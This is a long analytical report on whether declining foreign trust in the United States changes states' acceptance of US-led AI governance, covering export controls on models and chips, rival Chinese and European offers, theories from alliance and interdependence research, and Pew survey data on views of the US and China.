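# How foreign distrust of the United States shapes acceptance of US-led AI governance

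## What the United States asks other states to accept

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, tests, trade restrictions and agreements that governments and companies use to try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. The United States has great influence over it because American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest models on public sale, and the American firm Nvidia designs most of the chips that such models run on. The US government wants other countries to build on this technology, respect American limits on who may buy it, and keep their distance from the rival arrangements that China leads. This is a bad time to ask, since foreign trust in the United States has fallen sharply. It is hard to tell whether that fall changes what other states do without first defining the terms, because "US-led AI governance" covers several things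 that have little in common, and "trust" and "acceptance" are almost as vague.

### The American position on international rules

The US government opposes global rules for AI. On 23 September 2026, the United Nations Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke for the United States, and the US mission to the UN published his speech. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) quotes its key line, that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported him as saying that worries about control of AI do not justify a pause or a new global structure, and that allies and partners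 should share in the benefits. According to a Turkish account, Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*, he would prefer each country to make its own arrangements for understanding and using the technology.

President Trump has taken the same position. The day before Kratsios spoke, he told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026). At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he granted that the technology had some bad elements that needed careful management (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). The administration had argued along these lines before the autumn.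 In New Delhi in February, Kratsios recalled that Vice President J.D. Vance had tried a year earlier, in Paris, to turn the conversation from safety to opportunity (Kratsios, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

The administration now calls AI "super intelligence", a term that appears in quotations in this report. According to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026), an internal State Department cable extended the term to emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but not to legal language. The leaders who spoke after Trump at the General Assembly kept saying "artificial intelligence".

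The United States does not object to every agreement. The Center on International Cooperation mentions a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. In November the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks at risk from China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times. The administration seems content with agreements among small groups on limited subjects, but it refuses a universal body with authority over American developers. Few other governments share that position. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's stance even with that of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping.

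### Four things to accept

Even if the US government wants no global rules, it still makes sense to speak of US-led governance, partly because the White House expects other countries to adopt US rules along with US AI products. Its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) lists among the purposes of AI exports that they will "promote U.S. standards and governance models".

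The US offer that most resembles ordinary governance is the AI safety framework, a set of procedures for assessing and limiting the risks of AI systems. The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as a voluntary guide for any organisation. The institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models, and the large developers publish their own frameworks. None of this binds a foreign state, and at the federal level little of it binds American developers. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 makes it policy to promote AI innovation and security by working with the private sector (Federal Register, 2026). It does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of models, according to Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence*. In late September, Trump and six AI companies signed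 a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

A foreign government needs little money to adopt an American framework, mainly for trained staff and paperwork. It takes a greater risk if it accepts American test results in place of its own, because it then depends on the testers to be candid and on the next administration to keep employing them.

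Export controls, by contrast, are legally binding limits on supplying chips, equipment, software or models to foreign countries or persons. The Commerce Department issues most of those that matter for AI. American companies that break them face fines and prosecution, and the rules also apply to foreign companies that resell American goods or, in some cases, use American technology to make their own. No general treaty obliges a foreign state to cooperate. It can accept the controls as a customer by agreeing to American conditions on where the chips go and who uses them, which limits its freedom of action. It can also accept them as a supplier by forbidding its own firms to sell what American firms may not, which means losing Chinese orders and may bring Chinese retaliation.

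In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Anthropic's newest models, so its restrictions on who may have American technology now cover models as well as chips. Experts in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* criticized the government for improvising its decisions about access to advanced models.

The United States also wants other states to adopt American AI models and the chips and data centres that run them. Companies sell these and the government promotes them. Kratsios (2025), in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, told ministers that the United States meant to be "the global partner of choice". The contract binds the buyer, and the sale may also depend on an export licence that the US government can change. Kazakhstan has signed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, to build what it calls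 a data center valley, according to ABC News' *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026).

Foreign governments argue most about dependence, largely by disputing what "sovereignty" means. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) offers allies "sovereign AI technologies" and contrasts "real AI sovereignty" with global governance. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads on economic affairs, prefers "innovation sovereignty". In June 2026 he defined it as the ability to contribute to tomorrow's breakthroughs, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), and told countries not to try to control every layer of the technology at home. He was attacking the idea of digital sovereignty, which is a state's ability to run essential digital services without another state's permission.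 A fast, legally domestic data centre on home soil may still not give a state that ability if it is full of American chips and runs closed American models.

Finally, the United States asks other states to join Pax Silica, the State Department's non-binding coalition on supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals. Membership formally requires little, but the State Department told the Associated Press that countries cannot be trusted partners while "substantively engaging" in initiatives that advance a competing vision. It is unclear how much engagement this rules out. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and three weeks later became a founding member of China's rival organisation.

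### The Chinese and European offers

China offers other states a seat in a new international body, training and cheap AI models. The body is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a China-led intergovernmental organization launched in Shanghai in July 2026, through which Kazakhstan, for example, hopes for a voice in setting standards. The training is part of what is called capacity-building, which consists of courses, equipment and advice for countries with few AI specialists. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, describe Chinese diplomats as on an "AI governance" offensive, and cite a UN meeting in May at which China's vice minister of science and technology spoke. Many of the models are open-weight, so anyone can download the parameters and run them on their own machines. A downloaded model keeps working whatever the Chinese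 government later decides, which appeals to states that worry about losing access. Emily Weinstein, of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, told Axios that China can often supply the surrounding infrastructure as well, free or far below American prices, and that countries which take it could end up reliant on equipment that does not work with American systems. Congress set up her commission to watch China, so she might be expected to stress the risk, but others have the same worry about depending on American equipment.

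The European Union's main offer is a law. The EU AI Act sets duties according to risk, and it binds any company that puts an AI system on the European market, wherever the company is based. States outside the Union don't have to sign anything. Their exporters comply if they want European customers, and their parliaments may copy the text. Acceptance requires legal work and sometimes delays a product launch, and it may also annoy the US government. Helberg presented the Declaration on AI Opportunity, which he unveiled at the Pax Silica summit in June 2026, as an alternative to treating AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". In return, the law changes only through a slow and public procedure, so foreign firms can see amendments coming. The Union cannot offer the technology itself on anything like the American or Chinese scale, and that weakens its own case for digital sovereignty,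 which it pressed after the controls on Anthropic's models.

### Dislike, distrust and threat perception

People who write about anti-American feeling often treat dislike, distrust and threat perception as one attitude. Dislike is an unfavourable opinion of a country. Pollsters usually report its opposite, favourability, as the share of people who say they have a favourable opinion. Distrust is the expectation that a state will be unreliable or will disregard one's interests. Threat perception is the belief that a state may use its power against one's own country.

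After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Germany showed considerable dislike of the United States but little distrust or fear. German opinion of the United States sank, but German governments continued to rely on the American nuclear guarantee. The United Arab Emirates could be a case of distrust without dislike or fear. Omran Sharaf, its assistant foreign minister, came to Washington for the Pax Silica event in June 2026 and told Axios that it was important for the United States to have its technology deployed around the world. He also described his country's goal as "strategic autonomy" and said it was too early to tell what decisions like the one on Anthropic would mean. His remarks were not hostile, but a government that wants autonomy from a supplier it likes may well be allowing for the chance that the supplier will let it down.

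Threat perception is harder to find without dislike or distrust, since few people like or trust a state that might attack them. The closest case is China, whose government accuses the United States of seeking an AI monopoly while restricting Chinese access to advanced chips, yet the two countries still have the narrow deal on AI incidents. A government can fear a rival and still expect it to keep a limited bargain that suits both sides.

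Plain disagreement is different from all of these. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Security Council that Britain would use its G20 presidency next year to seek a single set of global standards for safe AI development, which is roughly what Kratsios had come to reject. Britain could hold that view and still trust the United States completely. Counting every refusal of an American proposal as distrust would misclassify cases like this.

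### From signing a text to relying on a system

Acceptance here means the action a state takes in response to a proposal. The steps below run roughly from the lightest commitment to the heaviest.

| Step | What the state does | What backing out takes |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse | Puts its name to a text | Silence at the next summit |
| Join | Takes a seat in a coalition or organisation | A letter, and some offence |
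| Legislate | Writes the standard or restriction into national law | Another law |
| Enforce | Inspects, fines, refuses licences | Fewer inspections, which nobody need announce |
| Buy | Pays for chips, models or computing | Waiting out the contract or writing off the equipment |
| Rely on | Runs services that would stop without the supplier | Rebuilding them on another system, perhaps over years |

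Whether a government accepts one step is weak evidence of whether it will accept the next, mostly because some steps require much greater sacrifices than others. Helberg announced in June 2026 that 35 countries had signed the Declaration on AI Opportunity. The signatures show that these governments saw more advantage than harm in signing, but not whether any of them would turn down a cheap Chinese data centre for the sake of the declaration. A government can also refuse every American text and still buy American chips because nobody else sells chips as good.

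Different people also make these decisions. A foreign ministry signs the declaration, a parliament passes the law, customs officers may or may not enforce it, and a procurement office buys the software that a hospital later depends on. These people may never have discussed the United States with one another. Timing also makes reliance, at the top of the scale, harder to interpret. A state that relies on American systems today may have chosen them ten years ago, when it trusted the United States more, and may already be planning to stop using them. Its present reliance would then be evidence of its earlier trust.

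### Governments, firms and publics

Distrust of the United States can be found in a country's government, its companies or most of its voters, and these groups can disagree. Companies buy models on price and quality, and many will keep an American supplier that their own government would like them to replace. Voters may resent an American president while their government is trying to secure American chips. Surveys mostly measure the opinions of the public, which does not negotiate coalitions or sign cloud contracts. Public opinion can still constrain a government, more in some countries than in others, but a poll is at best indirect evidence of what a ministry will do.

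The American side is divided in the same way. At the Security Council meeting where Kratsios argued against global governance, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked governments for safeguards, and Amodei wanted common standards for testing. A foreign official could well trust Anthropic's engineers but distrust the White House. That is a problem for the official because the White House can decide whether Anthropic may sell abroad.

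## Why distrust might or might not change what states do

An official who distrusts the White House may still buy from an American company, because the alternatives are worse or because nobody at home is paying attention. Political scientists have long argued about when governments act on their distrust, mostly in work on alliances, sanctions and the Iraq war. Almost none of this work is about AI, but most of it yields predictions that apply to AI too.

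### Threat and hedging

Walt (1988) argued in *Testing theories of alliance formation* that states ally against the most threatening state, rather than the strongest, as an older theory held. In his account, the threat a state poses depends on its power, how near it is, how well it can attack, and what others believe it intends. He tested the idea on the alliances of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan, but it also helps explain the Cold War. In 1950 the United States produced about 40 percent of the world's output and the Soviet Union 13.5 percent, yet most of Western Europe sided with the Americans.

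Distrust alone plays a small part in this theory. A government near China could think the United States unreliable and still accept American export controls, because it worries more about the Chinese navy. The prediction changes if distrust grows into fear of the United States itself. *The Predatory Hegemon* (Walt, 2026) reports that in December 2025 Danish military intelligence warned that the United States no longer ruled out military force even against allies. If many governments came to share that worry, the theory predicts that they would start working together to do without American AI, perhaps with Chinese help.

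Walt argues that the United States under Trump tries to extract concessions from friends and rivals alike, but he thinks it is too strong to face "a vast countervailing coalition". He expects something closer to hedging, in which states keep ties with rival powers to avoid depending on either. Shortly after Trump raised the tariff on Indian goods to 50 percent in August 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi flew to Tianjin, China, for a summit with the Chinese and Russian leaders. Canada set a goal of doubling its non-US exports within a decade. Japan and South Korea won lower tariffs by promising to invest billions in the American economy, but they spread the payments over many years and may never make all of them. Walt adds that one-sided deals encourage this sort of shirking, since the United States cannot check on dozens of partners at once.

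These examples are clearer evidence of hedging than of distrust, because a 50 percent tariff gives any government a reason to look for other markets, however much it trusts Washington. They still suggest what hedging might look like in AI governance. A hedging government would sign American texts and also join Chinese bodies, as Kazakhstan has done. It would buy from both sides and put little effort into enforcing American rules. It would look like a willing partner if judged only by the texts it signed and the bodies it joined.

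### Control of the hub

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) focuses more on what a powerful state can do to others than on what they think of it. Global networks of money and information tend to develop hubs, which are points with far more connections than the rest. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information from what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and can also cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). When Trump reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign firms, some with no presence in the United States. These firms had to take the penalties seriously largely because the United States is so important to the global financial network.

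A government with authority over a hub can use the hub only if its domestic institutions allow this. In the messaging network through which banks arrange transfers, the United States and its allies could gather information and exclude a country, so long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could make American companies hand over information without asking its allies, but in 2019 Farrell and Newman thought it lacked the institutions to demand that those companies cut off another state. The US government has since found a legal way to do this for AI models, through the export controls of June 2026.

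Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence in terms of a "bargaining advantage", so the state that controls a network's hub may never have to cut off access to it. A government that relies on American models and fears losing them has a reason to comply with American wishes on other matters. Distrust could therefore increase acceptance for a while, and anyone who counted only signatures would mistake that acceptance for goodwill. Later the same government would look for a way to end its dependence. If Farrell and Newman are right, the governments most vulnerable to a cutoff should be the ones that diversify, including some that like the United States a great deal, and they should do so faster once someone has shown that access can be cut off.

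Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose older account of interdependence Farrell and Newman criticise, doubted that hubs give such lasting power. They thought several hubs could exist and that the imbalances would shrink as others filled the gaps. Chinese open-weight models fit this argument rather well, since a downloaded model can run without a hub. But it still needs chips, where the American position is much stronger.

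### Opinion and policy after the invasion of Iraq

Foreign opinion of the United States fell sharply around the invasion of Iraq in 2003, which gave political scientists a chance to look for consequences. Keohane and Peter Katzenstein edited the best-known attempt, *Anti-Americanisms in World Politics* (2007). Their opening chapter, *Varieties of anti-Americanism*, separates opinion, distrust and bias by how open a person is to new information. People with a merely critical opinion change their minds when the facts change, biased people screen the facts out, and distrustful people are somewhere between.

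Indonesians, for instance, became much more favourable to the United States after its relief effort for the December 2004 tsunami, which suggests that many of them had held only an opinion. On the other hand, focus group participants in Indonesia and Egypt thought their countries had received millions of dollars in American aid over a decade, when the true figures were $1 billion and $7.3 billion. Katzenstein and Keohane attribute the error to negative attitudes, though people who like the United States might guess just as badly.

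They remark that distrustful people are likely to demand more evidence or compensation before they support American policies. A distrustful government may therefore accept US-led AI governance but ask for more in return.

In the chapter *The Political Consequences of Anti-Americanism*, Keohane and Katzenstein (2005) looked for effects on policy and found surprisingly few. All 26 NATO members contributed to the alliance's force in Afghanistan even as anti-American feeling rose. On Iraq, Keohane and Katzenstein compared a 2002 poll with the US Senate's list of 49 members of the "Coalition of the Willing". The median share of people with a favourable view of the United States was 63 percent in democracies that stayed out, only nine points lower than in democracies that joined.

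Judith Kelley studied how states responded when the Bush administration asked nearly all of them to promise not to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and similar offences. None of the 27 states that had ratified the court's treaty and had a strong commitment to the rule of law agreed, while 21 of the 44 ratifiers with a weaker commitment did. Among ratifiers with polling data, the public was friendlier to the United States in those that agreed, but those states were also less democratic, and Kelley found no convincing link between public opinion and a state's decision. Governments seem to have refused because they took their earlier promise to the court seriously.

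Consumers behaved in much the same way. In a December 2004 poll, 20 percent of European and Canadian consumers said they were consciously avoiding American products. But Keohane and Katzenstein found that the European revenues of Coca-Cola, McDonald's and Nike grew by over a third on average between 2000–01 and 2003–04, while those of three European competitors grew by about a quarter. Coca-Cola's figure includes Asia, which probably inflates the American average, but there is no sign that a boycott hurt sales. This is a good reason to be careful with polls in which people say they would rather not use American AI.

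Keohane and Katzenstein thought that anti-Americanism might have tipped a few close decisions, such as the Turkish parliament's refusal in March 2003 to let American forces attack Iraq from Turkey. They also saw that a government may not ask for something it expects to be refused. If American diplomats made Pax Silica non-binding because they knew that few states would sign anything stronger, distrust would have had a large effect without any state having to refuse.

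The worry about long-term effects is harder to test. Princeton University's *Book uncovers layers of anti-U.S. sentiment* (2007), an interview about the book, warns that negative opinion could harden into distrust and bias, after which even a changed American policy would get little credit. If hardening takes years, we can infer little about 2030 from a lack of visible effects in 2026.

### When the public cares

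Goldsmith and Horiuchi (2012), in *In Search of Soft Power*, thought Keohane and Katzenstein had given up too early. They argued that leaders heed public opinion of American policy when an issue is salient, meaning the public cares about it, because only then does ignoring public opinion hurt them politically. They used surveys from 58 countries, conducted between June 2002 and May 2003, in which respondents said whether American foreign policy had a positive, negative or no effect on their own country. Their measure is the share answering "positive" minus the share answering "negative". This is closer to distrust than favourability is, because it concerns the respondent's own interests.

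They used this measure to predict three decisions in 2003: whether a country sent troops to Iraq, whether an agreement protecting Americans from the International Criminal Court came into force, and how often the country voted with the United States on UN resolutions that the State Department considered important. These issues received very different amounts of attention. Newspapers outside the United States ran about ten times as many articles a month on the Iraq war as on the court, and usually more than twenty times as many as on the General Assembly.

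Goldsmith and Horiuchi fitted a probit model, a standard regression for yes-or-no outcomes, to the troop and court decisions, and an ordinary linear regression to the votes. They controlled for alliances, American aid, trade, wealth, democracy and several other factors. They then estimated how each outcome would change in an otherwise average country if public opinion moved from one standard deviation below the mean to one above, roughly from hostile to friendly.

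| Decision in 2003 | Hostile public | Friendly public |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of sending troops to Iraq | 0.2% | 64.1% |
| Probability that a court immunity agreement came into force | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Share of important UN votes cast with the United States | 47.5% | 55.8% |

The estimated effect of opinion on sending troops is enormous, and probably too large. Only 22 of the 58 countries sent troops, which is few for a model with a dozen predictors, and adding the controls multiplied the coefficient on opinion by more than five. Without controls, the coefficients imply that the probability of sending troops rises from about 20 percent to about 57 percent. That is still a big difference, but it could have other explanations.

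The result on troops also held up in several checks. Governments might have persuaded their publics before announcing a decision, so Goldsmith and Horiuchi repeated the analysis with surveys from before the invasion. Opinion still predicted decisions on troops and UN votes, but no longer predicted the court agreements. Another check used general liking for the United States and for Americans to isolate the effect of opinion. Only the effect on troops remained, and this check covered just 25 countries.

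The disagreement with Keohane and Katzenstein comes partly from what each pair counted. The Senate's list included countries that gave little more than their name, and even Turkey, whereas sending soldiers is a serious step. Turkey's leaders had wanted to help and expected $26 billion from the United States in return, but 66 percent of Turks thought American policy was bad for their country. In Bulgaria, where only 28 percent thought so, parliament approved participation by 165 votes to none. But in October 2003, as Keohane and Katzenstein note, a new Turkish government won approval to send troops to Iraq while a strong majority of Turks still opposed involvement.

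Salience is also hard to separate from the stakes in this study. Sending soldiers to a war is more newsworthy and more dangerous than voting in the General Assembly, so leaders may have listened to the public because lives were at risk. The difference matters for AI, where a government can commit billions to chips and data centres without most voters noticing. Public opinion should have little effect on such a purchase if leaders respond to salience, but it could have a large effect if they respond to the stakes.

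Later research has tested whether foreign opinion can recover, which matters for how long any effect of distrust would last. *Spinning the Globe?* (Goldsmith and Horiuchi 2009) found that visits by American leaders at first improved opinion of US policy, but that the effect weakened once the Iraq war began. It also found some evidence that visits eventually backfired. *Does Public Diplomacy Sway Foreign Public Opinion?* (Goldsmith, Horiuchi and Matush 2021) widened the test to 15 leaders from nine countries, with 32,456 respondents in 38 host countries. It found that visits can shift opinion, and that in most cases a stronger military gave the visiting country no advantage. Chinese and European leaders can presumably win over foreign publics this way too. Neither study examined whether the change in opinion affected government decisions.

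### Other reasons to say yes or no

A state may accept an American proposal for reasons unrelated to trust, most obviously because it depends on American protection. European Union leaders accepted what Walt calls a one-sided trade deal in July 2025, hoping to keep Trump's support for Ukraine. A government in that position might also accept American AI terms, and trust the United States less afterwards. Fear of China can lead a state to accept even without American pressure, since a state with a Chinese border dispute has its own reasons to keep advanced chips from the Chinese army. To separate these motives from trust, researchers could compare states whose publics are equally distrustful but whose security depends on the United States to different degrees.

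Price and quality probably explain most purchases. If so, buyers would leave American suppliers when a rival offers something as good for less, and their departures would follow product launches more closely than diplomatic quarrels.

Side payments are the investment, aid, tariff relief or chips that a state gets in return for agreeing. They do not always work, as the Turkish vote showed. Walt's *The origins of alliances* found that foreign aid mattered less than threats in the choice of allies in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979. But joining a non-binding coalition is a much smaller commitment than an alliance, so a modest payment may be enough. The size of the payment is still worth recording, because a distrustful government may ask for more instead of refusing.

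Domestic industrial policy can make distrust look more influential than it is. A government that wants to subsidise its own AI companies can cite American unreliability as a reason, but it might have paid the subsidy anyway. One test is whether it also shuts out suppliers from countries it trusts. If it does, it is protecting its own firms.

### The price of a possible cut-off

A simple calculation shows how distrust could matter and still be hard to see. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that a health ministry must choose between an American model on the supplier's servers and a weaker open-weight model on its own machines. The American model is worth an extra $100 million a year to the ministry. If the US government cut off access, stalled services and rebuilding would cost $1 billion. Call the extra value V, the yearly probability of a cut-off p, and its cost C. The ministry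 should choose the American model as long as

V > p × C

which here means as long as p is below 10 percent.

A ministry that trusts the United States might put p at 2 percent. The expected loss is then $20 million a year, and the American model is better than the alternative by $80 million. If distrust raises p to 8 percent, the expected loss rises to $80 million, but the American model is still better by $20 million. At 15 percent, the expected loss is $150 million, which makes the American model worse by $50 million, and the ministry should switch.

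The ministry can also buy the American model and keep the open-weight one ready as a fallback. Suppose this costs $30 million a year and reduces the damage from a cut-off to $300 million. The figures below show the yearly advantage over using the open-weight model alone.

| Probability of a cut-off | American model alone | American model with fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $80 million | $64 million |
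| 8% | $20 million | $46 million |
| 15% | −$50 million | $25 million |
| 25% | −$150 million | −$5 million |

The fallback becomes worthwhile once p passes about 4 percent, but the ministry should give up the American model only if p passes about 23 percent. Between those values, distrust leads the ministry to add the fallback, but it keeps buying the American model, so sales figures would not reflect the change.

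A better product can outweigh a lot of distrust, so distrust has the most effect where rival products are almost as good. If the American model's extra value doubled to $200 million, the ministry would come out $95 million ahead with a fallback even at a 25 percent risk. If the open-weight model improved and cut that extra value to $20 million, a fallback would cost more than the advantage it protected, and the ministry should leave as soon as p passed 2 percent.

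The sum leaves out some things that matter to governments. A Chinese or European supplier could also cut off a hosted service, so the ministry should compare that risk with the risk of a US cutoff. The ministry may also refuse to put hospitals at risk whatever the benefit, in which case the expected loss understates how much the risk matters to it. And its own government can try to lower p by staying on good terms with Washington.

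### Predictions for AI

If distrust strongly affects what states do, it should affect even decisions that few voters notice, after accounting for security, price and the other motives. If it matters only on issues that voters follow closely, we should see governments resist US-led AI governance in public and cooperate in private.

| Evidence | Distrust matters greatly | Only on salient issues | Hardly at all |
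|---|---|---|---|
| Summit texts and UN votes | Support for US positions falls across the board | Support falls on the few votes that make headlines | Votes follow long-held policy positions |
| Coalitions | Distrustful states stay out, or charge more to join | States stay out where membership becomes a public quarrel | States join for security or money |
| Export controls | Partners enforce them less as trust falls | Quiet enforcement continues | Enforcement follows dependence on the US and fear of China |
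| Laws and standards | States avoid American frameworks even when they are cheap and useful | States avoid American labels but copy the technical content | States copy whatever suits their firms and regulators |
| Purchases and use | Buyers pay extra for fallbacks or non-American systems | Prominent public contracts move, ordinary business does not | Buyers follow price and quality |

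## What opinion surveys show about trust in the United States, China and the European Union

Testing these predictions requires a measure of distrust. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked people abroad about the United States for more than two decades, in more countries than most surveys cover. Most of its questions concern the United States in general, but in 2025 it also asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI.

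### The fall in American standing

Pew interviewed 42,151 adults in 36 countries and territories between 8 February and 13 May 2026. *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Wike, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reported that a median of 37 percent had a favourable view of the United States and 57 percent an unfavourable one. A median is the middle figure when the countries are ranked, so Singapore counts as much as India. Favourability ranged from 81 percent in Israel to 9 percent in the West Bank and East Jerusalem. Among the 24 countries that Pew had also surveyed a year earlier, favourability had significantly fallen in 15 and risen only in Mexico.

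Favourability questions measure how much people like the United States. Pew also asked about both parts of distrust, which are whether people see the United States as reliable and whether they think it considers other countries' interests. The share of Canadians who called the United States a somewhat or very reliable partner to their country fell from 83 percent in 2022 to 35 percent in 2026. Over the same period, the share fell from 83 to 31 percent in Sweden, from 79 to 37 percent in Australia and from 76 to 59 percent in Japan. It did not fall much in Hungary or Israel.

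Measuring from 2022 somewhat exaggerates these falls, because American standing was unusually high that year. Russia invaded Ukraine that February, which probably made American protection look more valuable. In 2021, 68 percent of Canadians and 62 percent of Swedes called the United States reliable, so the falls since then are 33 and 31 points, compared with 48 and 52 points since 2022. In South Korea the share rose from 58 percent in 2021 to 83 percent in 2022, then fell to 57 percent in 2026, one point below its 2021 level.

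In 2026, a median of 32 percent of people thought the United States takes the interests of countries like theirs into account. The share had dropped since 2023 in 19 of the 22 countries with comparable figures. The table shows the results for this question and the other two.

| Country (2026) | Favourable view of the US | US is a reliable partner | US considers the interests of countries like theirs |
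|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 19% | 31% | 8% |
| Canada | 33% | 35% | 18% |
| South Africa | 35% | 46% | 42% |
| United Kingdom | 41% | 49% | 26% |
| South Korea | 45% | 57% | 21% |
| Poland | 49% | 57% | 22% |
| Japan | 50% | 59% | 27% |
| Philippines | 56% | 81% | 74% |
| Israel | 81% | 87% | 68% |

Most Poles, South Koreans and Japanese call the United States reliable, although only about a quarter or fewer think it considers their interests. All three publics live near a state they have reason to fear, so they may expect American help because it serves American interests. Such publics could tolerate American terms on AI that they thought unfair, as Walt's theory of threat would predict. Most Swedes and Canadians don't expect the United States to be reliable or to consider their interests.

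The question about interests also has the longest history, and the answers show that opinion can recover. The share of Germans who thought the United States considered their interests fell from 53 percent in 2002 to 27 percent in 2007. By 2009, after Barack Obama had replaced George W. Bush, it was 54 percent. It fell to 19 percent in 2018, under Trump, then rose to 51 percent in 2021 and 60 percent in 2023. It is now 23 percent. People who are biased in Katzenstein and Keohane's sense screen out new facts and would not have changed their answers like this, so most Germans seem to have been reacting to American policy and to the president of the day. This is reassuring for American diplomats who can wait for another president, but less so for a ministry that wants a supplier for the next ten years, since American policy may change two or three times in that time.

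Pew also asked about eight of Trump's policies. In the median country, 14 percent approved of his handling of Greenland, 18 percent of his tariffs and 20 percent of his dealings with Iran. None of the eight concerned technology. Someone who resents the tariffs has no special reason to think that American scientists test AI models badly, but may well worry that a president who uses trade to pressure allies would do the same with access to AI. This kind of distrust should therefore discourage reliance on American systems more than it discourages the use of American safety frameworks.

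### China moves ahead

Schulman, Silver and colleagues (2026), in *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.*, used the same survey to compare the two powers. They followed 20 countries that Pew has surveyed every year since 2023, and found these medians:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable view of the US | 58% | 54% | 48% | 36% |
| Favourable view of China | 32% | 33% | 38% | 46% |
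| Confidence in the US president | 54% | 47% | 32% | 21% |
| Confidence in Xi Jinping | 19% | 19% | 25% | 31% |

In 25 of the 36 places in the 2026 survey, more people had a favourable view of China than of the United States, according to Michigan Public's *China and Xi favored over U.S. and Trump in many nations* (2026). The United States led in only six: Israel, Poland, and four Asian countries with a history of disputes or rivalry with China (Japan, India, South Korea and the Philippines). In Canada, the share of people with a favourable view of the United States fell from 57 percent in 2023 to 33 percent in 2026, while the share with a favourable view of China rose from 14 to 44 percent.

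Huang argues in *China Now Outranks the United States in Global Favorability* that the reversal is due more to American decline than to a Chinese surge. The medians support him, though not overwhelmingly. The United States led by 26 points in 2023, and China now leads by 10. The American fall accounts for 22 points of this 36-point swing and the Chinese rise for 14, so if China's rating had not changed, the United States would still lead by 4 points.

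Another survey, published in September 2026, casts some doubt on the rise in China's standing. Ruberry (2026), in *Global survey finds sinking trust in US, Chinese leadership*, reported that trust in both countries' leadership was falling. The person who commissioned the survey said that people discussing global problems "are no longer asking what do the Americans think". The two surveys agree about the United States. They may differ on China because they covered different countries, or because people may warm to China as a country while doubting it as a leader.

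Pew Research Center's *Views of China and Xi Are Improving Globally* (2026) notes that opinion of China tends to be worse in wealthier countries, with Singapore a clear exception. Nine in ten Pakistanis like China, compared with 11 percent of Japanese. A survey that includes more middle-income countries will therefore usually produce a better result for China, even if nobody has changed their mind.

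Pew asked further questions about foreign policy in 17 middle-income countries. A median of 69 percent called China a reliable partner, and 49 percent said this of the United States. A median of 57 percent thought China took the interests of countries like theirs into account, compared with 42 percent for the United States. Answers varied widely between countries. In Pakistan, 84 percent called China reliable and 36 percent said this of the United States, while in the Philippines the figures were 42 and 81 percent. Schulman and colleagues found no clear difference in Argentina, Brazil, Colombia or Peru, although people in all four were much more likely to accuse the United States than China of interfering in other countries.

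Accusing the United States of interference doesn't seem to be a reliable sign of feeling threatened by it. A median of 75 percent in the 17 countries say that the United States interferes a great deal or a fair amount in other countries' affairs, and 45 percent say so of China. But 75 percent of Filipinos say this of the United States, and they are among the people who trust it most. So do 83 percent of Americans, who presumably don't fear an attack by their own country. Many respondents seem to be describing what a superpower does, and some may welcome it.

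The United States still has one advantage over China that could matter for AI, which is its reputation for respecting personal freedoms. Across the 36 places, a median of 39 percent think the American government respects its people's personal freedoms, compared with 26 percent for the Chinese government. People who worry about surveillance might therefore still prefer American rules, but the advantage is shrinking. In Sweden, the American figure fell from 61 percent in 2021 to 27 percent in 2026, and Mexicans now rate China above the United States on freedoms.

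### Opinion during the Iran war

The United States and Israel launched air strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, when the Pew Research Center had begun interviewing in a few countries and was about to start in the rest. Pew's *What happens when war breaks out in the middle of a survey* (2026) explains how the researchers used this timing to check whether opinion changed as the war went on.

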